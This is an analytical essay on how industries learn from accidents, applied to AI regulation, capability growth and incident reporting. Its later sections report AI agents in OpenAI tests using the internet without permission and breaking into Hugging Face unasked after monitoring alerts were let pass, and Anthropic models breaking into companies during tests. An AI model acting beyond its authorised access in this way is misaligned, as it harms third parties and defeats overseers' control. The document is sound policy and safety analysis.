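Worldwide, the risk of dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT News. The midpoints of these periods are 47.5 years apart, so the halving time is

$$T = \frac{47.5}{\log_2(13.7/0.35)} \approx 9 \text{ years}$$

Stopping at 2008–17 gives almost the same answer, so the result does not depend on the pandemic years. Individual airlines' records go back further. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) lists American Airlines' accidents of all kinds, which fell from 24.8 per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86, also halving about every nine years.

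American roads improved much more slowly. The Federal Highway Administration reports 24.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 1921 and 1.19 in 2024, which gives a halving time of 24 years. The National Safety Council uses somewhat different criteria for counting deaths. Its rate fell from 18.65 in 1923 (*Car Crash Deaths and Rates*) to 1.30 in 2024, which gives a halving time of 26 years.

The halving time depends more on the years chosen than on the data series. In the federal figures, the death rate halved every 21 years from 1921 to 1966 and every 20 years from 1966 to 2014. The rate was higher in 2024 than in 2014, so extending the second period to 2024 raises its halving time to 26 years. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, starts in 1975 and reports a 64 percent fall by 2024, a halving time of 33 years.

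*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) followed 47 American nuclear reactors that opened before 1976. Its figures imply that unplanned outages, which usually result from equipment failure or operator error, fell from about 10.2 per year of operation in 1976–79 to 4.2 in 1986–91.

| Measure | Period | Old rate | New rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline deaths per million boardings, worldwide | 1968–77 to 2018–22 | 2.86 | 0.073 | 9 years |
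| US road deaths per 100 million miles | 1921 to 2024 | 24.08 | 1.19 | 24 years |
| Unplanned outages per year of operation, 47 US reactors | 1976–79 to 1986–91 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 9 years |
| Accidents per 100 US chemical sites under EPA's rule | 2014 to 2023 | 1.19 | 0.70 | 12 years |

Only the first two rows measure deaths. Halving the number of outages may not halve the chance of a meltdown. Another nuclear measure, the NRC's count of significant events, halved every 2.6 years between 1985 and 1997.

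Rare disasters may follow a different pattern from small accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimated the cost of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, counting each death as $6 million. The rate of accidents costing at least $20 million fell until Chernobyl, then stayed roughly stable at about three per 1,000 reactor-years. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) also found that incidents became about 70 percent less frequent after Chernobyl, but that efforts to limit the damage had not improved much.

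The typical accident in this group became cheaper after Three Mile Island. The median cost was $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards, although part of the fall may come from companies reporting more small events. But the most expensive accidents became more extreme. After 1980, the chance that an accident in this group cost more than $x$ million was roughly

$$P(\text{cost} > x) = \left(\frac{20}{x}\right)^{0.55}$$

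Accidents that cost ten times as much are only about three and a half times as rare. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 percent of the cost of all 174 accidents. An industry could halve its number of accidents several times and still lose more in the next one than in all the previous ones combined.

### Quick responses and slow ones

Inquiries often reported, and new organisations often formed, within months of an accident. The Flixborough inquiry reported after ten months, and President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island after seven. American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) about nine months after Three Mile Island, and governments agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl.

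Rules usually took years. British regulators took two and a half years after the first Comet crash off Italy to require better fatigue tests, and American regulators took seven years after Bhopal to issue a process safety rule. Crew training took more than nineteen years to become compulsory for all American airline pilots. Replacing equipment can add decades, especially for cars, because regulators mostly set standards for new cars and Americans already have almost 300 million vehicles.

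An organisation that is set up quickly can still take years to produce results. Every American company operating or building a reactor had joined INPO by the end of 1980, but David and colleagues found that most of the reduction in a running reactor's risk of an unplanned outage came only in 1986–91. Their estimate allowed for how recently the reactor had refuelled and how long its last shutdown had been. The delay is plausible because companies had to hire instructors and build training equipment. They had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988.

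The fastest responses usually came when a remedy was ready. Soviet engineers had already proposed many of the changes that their government announced within six weeks of Chernobyl, and the government controlled every reactor that needed them. Edward Curtis was already planning a new air traffic system when the Grand Canyon collision made Congress willing to pay for one. Responses also tended to be faster when an accident threatened the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did, or killed many people at once, and car crashes rarely did either.

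Speed can be dangerous if nobody knows what needs fixing, as when BOAC's Comets returned to service ten weeks after the Elba crash.

### Studies of how organisations learn

Some researchers have tested whether companies become safer after their own accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 types and measured how varied each airline's causes were, using

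$$D = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of causes of type $i$. An accident caused by two mechanical faults and a pilot's mistake scores 0.64. One caused by a mechanical fault, a pilot's mistake and a maintenance mistake scores 1.10.

Airlines whose earlier accidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with about 0.9 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, where the average was about four. This may be because varied causes make managers look beyond the person who made the last mistake. An executive at one airline described two accidents in the same year, one after a pilot took off without removing ice and the other after mechanics forgot to replace some engine covers. The airline eventually realised that the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying because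 it put so much emphasis on leaving on time.

Specialist airlines, which had simpler fleets, got most of the benefit. Airlines with more complicated operations seemed to learn more from other airlines' accidents and from general improvements in technology.

Blaming individuals may make other accidents more likely. *Driven to Distraction* examined accidents reported by American gas pipeline companies from 2002 to 2012. After a failure caused by human error, companies had fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes, probably because managers had limited attention.

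*Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, compared learning from failure with learning from success across more than 4,600 rocket launches from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. They learned little from near misses.

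Organisations forget even the lessons they learn from failure. If they lost 11 percent of the remaining lessons each year, about half would be gone in six years. At that rate, by the time NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, it would have kept about 14 percent of what it learned from losing Challenger in 1986.

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler used those two accidents to develop a theory of forgetting and tested it on 146 drug companies. Between 1997 and 2004, 48 of the companies had a serious error, such as having to withdraw an unsafe drug. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that these 48 companies then applied for fewer patents and did more testing, but that the effect wore off. New executives, staff turnover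 and pressure from investors encouraged forgetting. Some of the decline may have been sensible, however, since a company can reasonably spend less time on a problem it has fixed.

There is also a statistical reason to be cautious about this research. Many studies predict each failure from an organisation's running totals of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that this method can find learning where there is none. In one simulated series of 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1 percent chance of failure, every past failure appeared to make the next failure about 3 percentage points less likely.

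To see why, suppose a company's rockets fail at random and its launches are grouped by the number of earlier failures. Each group is a run of successes ending in one failure, because that failure puts the next launch in a new group. The failure is always the launch in its group with the most earlier successes, so the method makes past successes appear to raise the risk of failure. To fit the overall failure rate, it must then make past failures appear to lower that risk.

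Bennett and Snyder list both the airline study and the rocket study among those using similar methods. They do not claim to have refuted either, and their criticism applies less directly to the finding about varied causes. They also tried a better method on about 112,000 American liver transplants and found no sign that hospitals learned from a patient's death. If anything, the next patient was slightly more likely to die. But they looked only at the next few operations after each death, so they could have missed lessons that took years to apply.

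Comparing organisations also misses safety improvements that they share. If one airline's crash leads to a rule that makes every airline safer, a study of whether that airline improved more than the others would not detect this benefit.

### Whether accidents caused the improvement

The road death rate fell about as fast in the 45 years before the 1966 Acts as in the 48 years after them, so nobody can credit federal rules with the whole decline. Charles Kahane estimates that vehicle technology accounts for only about half of the fall in occupants' risk between 1960 and 2012, and manufacturers adopted some of that technology voluntarily. The Acts may still have helped, because the death rate had been rising since 1961 and engineers and drivers may already have made the easiest improvements.

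One of the largest improvements came from an attempt to save petrol. States set their own speed limits until Congress introduced a national maximum of 55 miles an hour during the oil crisis that began in late 1973. Road deaths fell from 55,096 in 1973 to 46,049 in 1974, although Americans drove only 2.5 percent fewer miles.

Airlines also had commercial reasons to buy safer equipment. They replaced piston engines with jets mainly because jets were faster and cheaper to run per passenger, but jets also broke down less often. Wealth and good government probably matter too, and may help explain why flying is still much more dangerous in some countries than in others. MIT News reports that the risk in the least safe countries had roughly halved by 2018–22. Those countries were improving about as fast as the safest ones, although in theory they could have caught up by copying them.

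Nuclear power offers a better test because the Three Mile Island accident was sudden. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as a natural experiment, after which the NRC permanently increased its pressure on safety. But state regulators also became more likely to stop companies from passing their costs on to customers, so the effect of the NRC's pressure is hard to isolate. David and colleagues found that outages fell mostly at plants that had done badly before the accident. This would be consistent with inspectors pushing the worst plants to improve, but some of those plants may just have had a few unlucky years and would have improved anyway.

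Liability and insurance are hard to separate from accidents, because both make accidents expensive for companies. A company that replaces a dangerous valve after paying damages, or after its insurer raises the premium because of a competitor's accident, is still responding to an accident, but without waiting for a regulator to act.

The hardest part of measuring an accident's effect is estimating what would have happened without it. Some reforms were already under way. Britain's main workplace safety law, for example, was in progress before the Flixborough chemical plant exploded. In other cases, an accident probably made a reform happen sooner. If a rule saves 100 lives a year and would have come ten years later without the accident, the accident accounts for about 1,000 of the lives saved, not all of them.

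Before many of the best-known accidents, someone already understood the danger. Engineers knew about the faults at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and officials knew that pilots could not always see each other. Those accidents mainly gave people in authority a reason to act. Engineers learned more from the Comet crashes, because de Havilland's own tests had convinced the company that the cabin was safe.

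## AI's pace of progress and the pace of its rules

Lawmakers have moved much faster on AI than they did on cars. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas Congress waited 67 years after the first American road death to regulate car design. But AI changes much more than cars did in the time it takes officials to write a rule.

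### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then give the same tasks to the model. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

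In early 2025 the longest horizon was around 50 minutes, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has since looked faster. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a LessWrong post, reports that a January 2026 revision cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, a little over four months.

Forecasters have had trouble keeping up. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

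In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent but could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

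OpenAI has tested its agents on its own researchers' work. In October, the agents completed about 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing code that runs finished models.

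These figures are much lower than METR's tests might suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally. Real research rarely has a clear goal and automatic grading. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is still improving fast.

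AI may also be speeding up its own development. In November METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which the company gave it unusual access. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

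People have taken up AI quickly too. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, less than three years after its release. In August 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40 percent of American adults aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, a faster start than the personal computer or the internet had. They also estimated that people used it during only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a user but depends on it much less than a commuter depends on a car.

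### When the rules apply

| Rule | First proposed | Applies from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on certain uses, such as social scoring | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU duties for developers of general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU power to fine those developers | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | April 2021 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
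| EU rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

The EU row for general-purpose models makes the original plan look better than it was. The 2021 proposal mainly regulated particular uses of AI, and lawmakers added duties for models like the one behind ChatGPT during negotiations. The later postponements came partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

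California's law also took longer than the table suggests. Legislators introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not require a model to pass a test before release. American chemical safety law also began with disclosure after Bhopal, and process safety rules followed years later.

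Federal policy has changed direction several times. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but in December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A later Trump order gave the government a somewhat greater role. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted the government to go further and make testing mandatory. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring it.

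### How many doublings pass before a rule applies

If capability doubles every $D$ months and a rule takes $L$ years, the number of doublings before the rule applies is

$$n = \frac{12L}{D}$$

| Rule | Years | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| British fatigue tests after the first Comet crash | 2.5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 4.3 | 7 | 13 |
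| European directive after Seveso | 6 | 10 | 18 |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, $D$. Suppose a model can do 12-hour tasks when an accident happens, and the rule takes six years, as the Seveso directive did. If $D$ is seven months, the models in use when the rule applies could do tasks that take a person more than seven years of full-time work. If $D$ is four months, those tasks would take a person about 1,600 years. That number is not a literal forecast, because the trend may not continue for six years and few single tasks are that long.

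The EU's AI Act provides a more modest check. When the Commission proposed it, the best model had a horizon of roughly ten seconds. By the time the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, the best models' horizon had doubled about nine times, to between one and two hours.

Capability doublings are not risk doublings, however. METR finds that a model's horizon at 80 percent reliability is about a fifth of its horizon at 50 percent. A curve that fits this gives a model with horizon $h$ a chance of completing a task of length $t$ of roughly

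$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{0.86}}$$

Suppose a cyberattack would take a skilled person 40 hours. A model with a 2.5-hour horizon would succeed about 8 percent of the time, one with a 40-hour horizon 50 percent, and one with a 160-hour horizon 77 percent. The first four doublings of the horizon make success about six times as likely, and the next two increase it by only about half. But an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has more than an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once with the weakest of these models, so the danger may be considerable long before the horizon reaches 40 hours.

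Some doublings of the time horizon are harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

Risk also depends on factors that time horizons don't measure, such as who can use the model, whether it attempts anything harmful, and whether defenders have already fixed the flaw it would exploit. A more capable model may cause fewer ordinary accidents because it makes fewer mistakes. The calculation is best read as a measure of how outdated a rule's assumptions may be when the rule takes effect.

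### Adapting to a capability that already exists

Some protections reduce the harm from an AI capability once it is available, without controlling the models. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation and distinguish it from measures that change what AI can do or who gets it. They think those measures will become harder to rely on as development gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

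Their framework groups responses to a harm by the stage at which they act. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its designs. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its staff's contact details (avoidance). It can train employees to recognise such emails and require a second person to approve access to sensitive files (defence). It can also store false designs among the real ones, so that a thief cannot trust what they have stolen (remedy). These measures do not depend on which model the criminal uses, so they should keep working for some time as models improve.

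Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2025 essay that society may have time to adapt to a dangerous capability, because it usually appears first in a few expensive models and becomes cheap and widely available later. She called this gap an "adaptation buffer". She argued that trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading would require very intrusive controls, and that governments should therefore use the buffer to prepare.

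In April 2026, Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a limited group of organisations. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted the organisations to repair important software before similar models became common.

The buffer may be short, however. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that models anyone could download trailed the best ones by about three months on average. That is long enough to patch a web browser, but probably not to replace old computers in thousands of hospitals, and it is far too short for any of the rules in the tables above. The buffer also offers no protection against harm that a model causes inside the company that built it, before anyone else has a copy.

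### The case that there is time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this worry rests on measuring the wrong thing. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says they expect AI's transformative effects to arrive "over decades." They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of better models, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their claim that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change."

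Their historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building around the work and retrained the staff, but those changes came about forty years after the first power stations. A hospital that wants AI to diagnose patients has to reorganize in a similar way and also satisfy regulators and insurers. If they are right, society will meet most of AI's dangers gradually, with time to learn from early failures.

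Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that laws against the catastrophic harms of future AI would be premature. A review in Jotwell, a journal where law professors recommend scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that people are bad at predicting a technology's social effects. Many expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but this did not happen on the scale they feared. The mental-health problems linked to flattering chatbots surprised most observers. The difficulty of prediction is a reason to learn from experience, but it also means the next serious harm may be one nobody has prepared for.

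Some of the evidence from 2026 fits their view. METR's new tests included tasks that need judgement, and models did much worse on these than on coding. Naam's comparison and the small share of working hours in which people used AI also fit this view.

The evidence from inside AI companies fits this view less well. These companies can use their own models to build better ones without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. A capability can also be dangerous before many people adopt it, since one criminal group using it may be enough to cause harm. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (oliviahelens) argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not show the technology is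 continuous with earlier ones.

Each side could be right about different rules. Officials writing standards for AI in hospitals may have many years, because hospitals will be slow to use it, but officials concerned with what happens inside a few leading AI companies probably have much less time.

### Amodei's proposal to pace development

If rules cannot be made fast enough, the remaining option is to slow the technology. Before Amodei reached this conclusion, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) argued for regulation modelled on the FAA, with compulsory outside tests and a government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency laws, partly because of the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. By June 2026 Amodei thought governments' early actions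 were at least a year behind the technology.

Three months later he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
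- Their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argues that researchers could now use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. Two years is six doublings at a four-month doubling time.

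Anthropic's steps so far are much smaller. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, sets out principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and again rejects a full pause. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Fourteen days, about a ninth of a four-month doubling, might be enough time to catch an obvious fault in a model, but not to write a rule about it.

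Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, puts more weight on learning from accidents. According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), he said in September that some accidents are unavoidable and that the industry should investigate each one, as aviation does. He also said companies should slow down if they cannot keep safety ahead of capability.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, was impatient with both of them. He told developers who wanted to slow down to "go ahead" and stop "pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right that a company can delay its own plans without permission, as Anthropic did. But competitors that agree to limit output may break competition law, and Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

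One company's pause may also achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that a pause by one laboratory would only "change who the front-runner is". If the leader is two weeks ahead and pauses for six, a rival builds the next most advanced model only two weeks later than the leader would have. The pause delays that model by the full six weeks only if the leader is at least six weeks ahead. American nuclear companies had a similar problem after Three Mile Island, and solved it by giving an industry body some power over every member.

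Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the leading company design the rules. Limits that apply to everyone would also protect that company's lead. This is a good reason for the government to set the limits, but a weaker reason to reject them.

### Whether AI can speed up the rules

AI might also shorten the time it takes to learn from accidents. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. AI already does some of this work on a small scale. For example, it wrote almost all the code ErnestScribbler used to check METR's figures. An AI system could also read every incident report an industry produces and look for patterns, which nobody was doing for American reactors before Three Mile Island.

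Designing good tests seems to be harder. METR asked models to invent new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI tester may also share a blind spot with the model it tests if the two were trained similarly, which would be a common-cause failure like the Browns Ferry fire.

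Rule-making would probably speed up least. Suppose a rule takes seven years, two for analysis and five for consultation, political bargaining and lawsuits. If AI cuts the analysis to two months, the rule still takes more than five years. Drug approval may speed up more, because much of the delay is in testing. Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept an AI simulation in place of an animal test.

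Regulators could do the same for AI itself by agreeing on a response before they need it. The AI Act already lets the Commission change, without a new law, the amount of computing power above which a model faces extra duties. A legislature could also decide in advance which test results would require a company to delay a release. The arguments and lawsuits would still take years, but they could begin before a dangerous model existed.

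## AI incidents and their investigation

People have to know about AI's failures to learn from them. For several years, nonprofit organisations and volunteers reading the news did most of the work of collecting reports of these failures.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Sean McGregor, the engineer who started it, took the idea from aviation, where designers can look up past failures to avoid repeating them. The database collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Its early entries include inappropriate videos in YouTube's app for children and a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the news.

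News stories usually describe what happened and who was harmed, but seldom explain why the system failed. Suppose a newspaper reports that a hospital's AI missed a tumour. An editor at the database can record the hospital, the product and the date. To find the cause, the editor would need the scan, the exact version of the model and perhaps its training data, but has no right to any of these. If a doctor had caught the mistake in time, the newspaper would probably never have heard of it.

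The databases also cannot show whether AI is becoming safer, because nobody publishes a measure of AI use comparable to flights or vehicle-miles. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses the AI Incident Database, counted 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, a rise of 56 percent. Incidents per use fell by 22 percent if people used AI twice as much in 2024 as in 2023, but rose by 25 percent if they used it only a quarter more. Part of the rise in the count may also come from journalists paying more attention.

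Self-driving cars are an exception, because road safety agencies already existed. The NTSB investigated the Arizona death and reported after twenty months. It found that the software never recognised the victim as a pedestrian, that the person supervising the car was looking at a phone, and that Uber had managed safety poorly. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Some companies also publish their mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates.

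Chatbots and software agents had no such agencies. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws. They downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August.

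| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and then resumes testing |
| 8–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
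| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

OpenAI had about six weeks of warning before the attack. The managers who handled the incident of 5 July did not realise what the agents had been doing, although another team had seen some of it in late May. A similar warning had stalled between departments at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor at Three Mile Island.

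OpenAI also resumed testing before it understood the problem. BOAC made the same mistake with the Comet in 1954.

OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

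After that, OpenAI moved quickly. It disclosed the attack the next day, shut down the unreleased model that had led it, and published a 37-page report 36 days later. The NTSB usually takes much longer to finish an investigation.

OpenAI also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to METR, three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment from the company. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they wrote a 91-page report on why the agents behaved as they did.

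They concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside their scope. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. As a result, nobody independent has explained why staff let the testing continue after the warnings. Much of the NTSB's report on the 2025 Washington collision dealt with that kind of question. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

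### What the reporting laws required

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, said the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold". The law covers only a few kinds of incident, such as death, physical injury and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, and only when they happen outside an evaluation. The San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill so that companies had to report hacking only if it caused physical harm.

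Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have found the weak monitoring before July.

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require incident reports within 72 hours. But Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that both states use essentially California's definition of a reportable incident, and that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met it. The shorter deadline therefore may not apply to such escapes.

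No federal law clearly requires a report either. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the case showed the need for better rules on sharing information.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. According to Euronext, Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies during tests, had informed them before telling the public.

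Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident under the EU AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models.

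The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies handed over voluntarily were insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Its requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

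### GovAI's recommendations

The EU can ask a company questions after an incident, but it does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from a think tank, makes seven recommendations to close gaps in the American and European rules. The Hugging Face incident shows why each might be useful:

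| Recommendation | Relevance to the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The public learned of the May and June warnings only afterwards |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | California's law leaves out incidents during evaluations |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided what outsiders could examine |
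| Make it easier to identify whose agent did something | Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators depended on records that OpenAI kept and supplied |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | Several state attorneys general took an interest in OpenAI's records |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | No American agency has to confirm that OpenAI's changes work |

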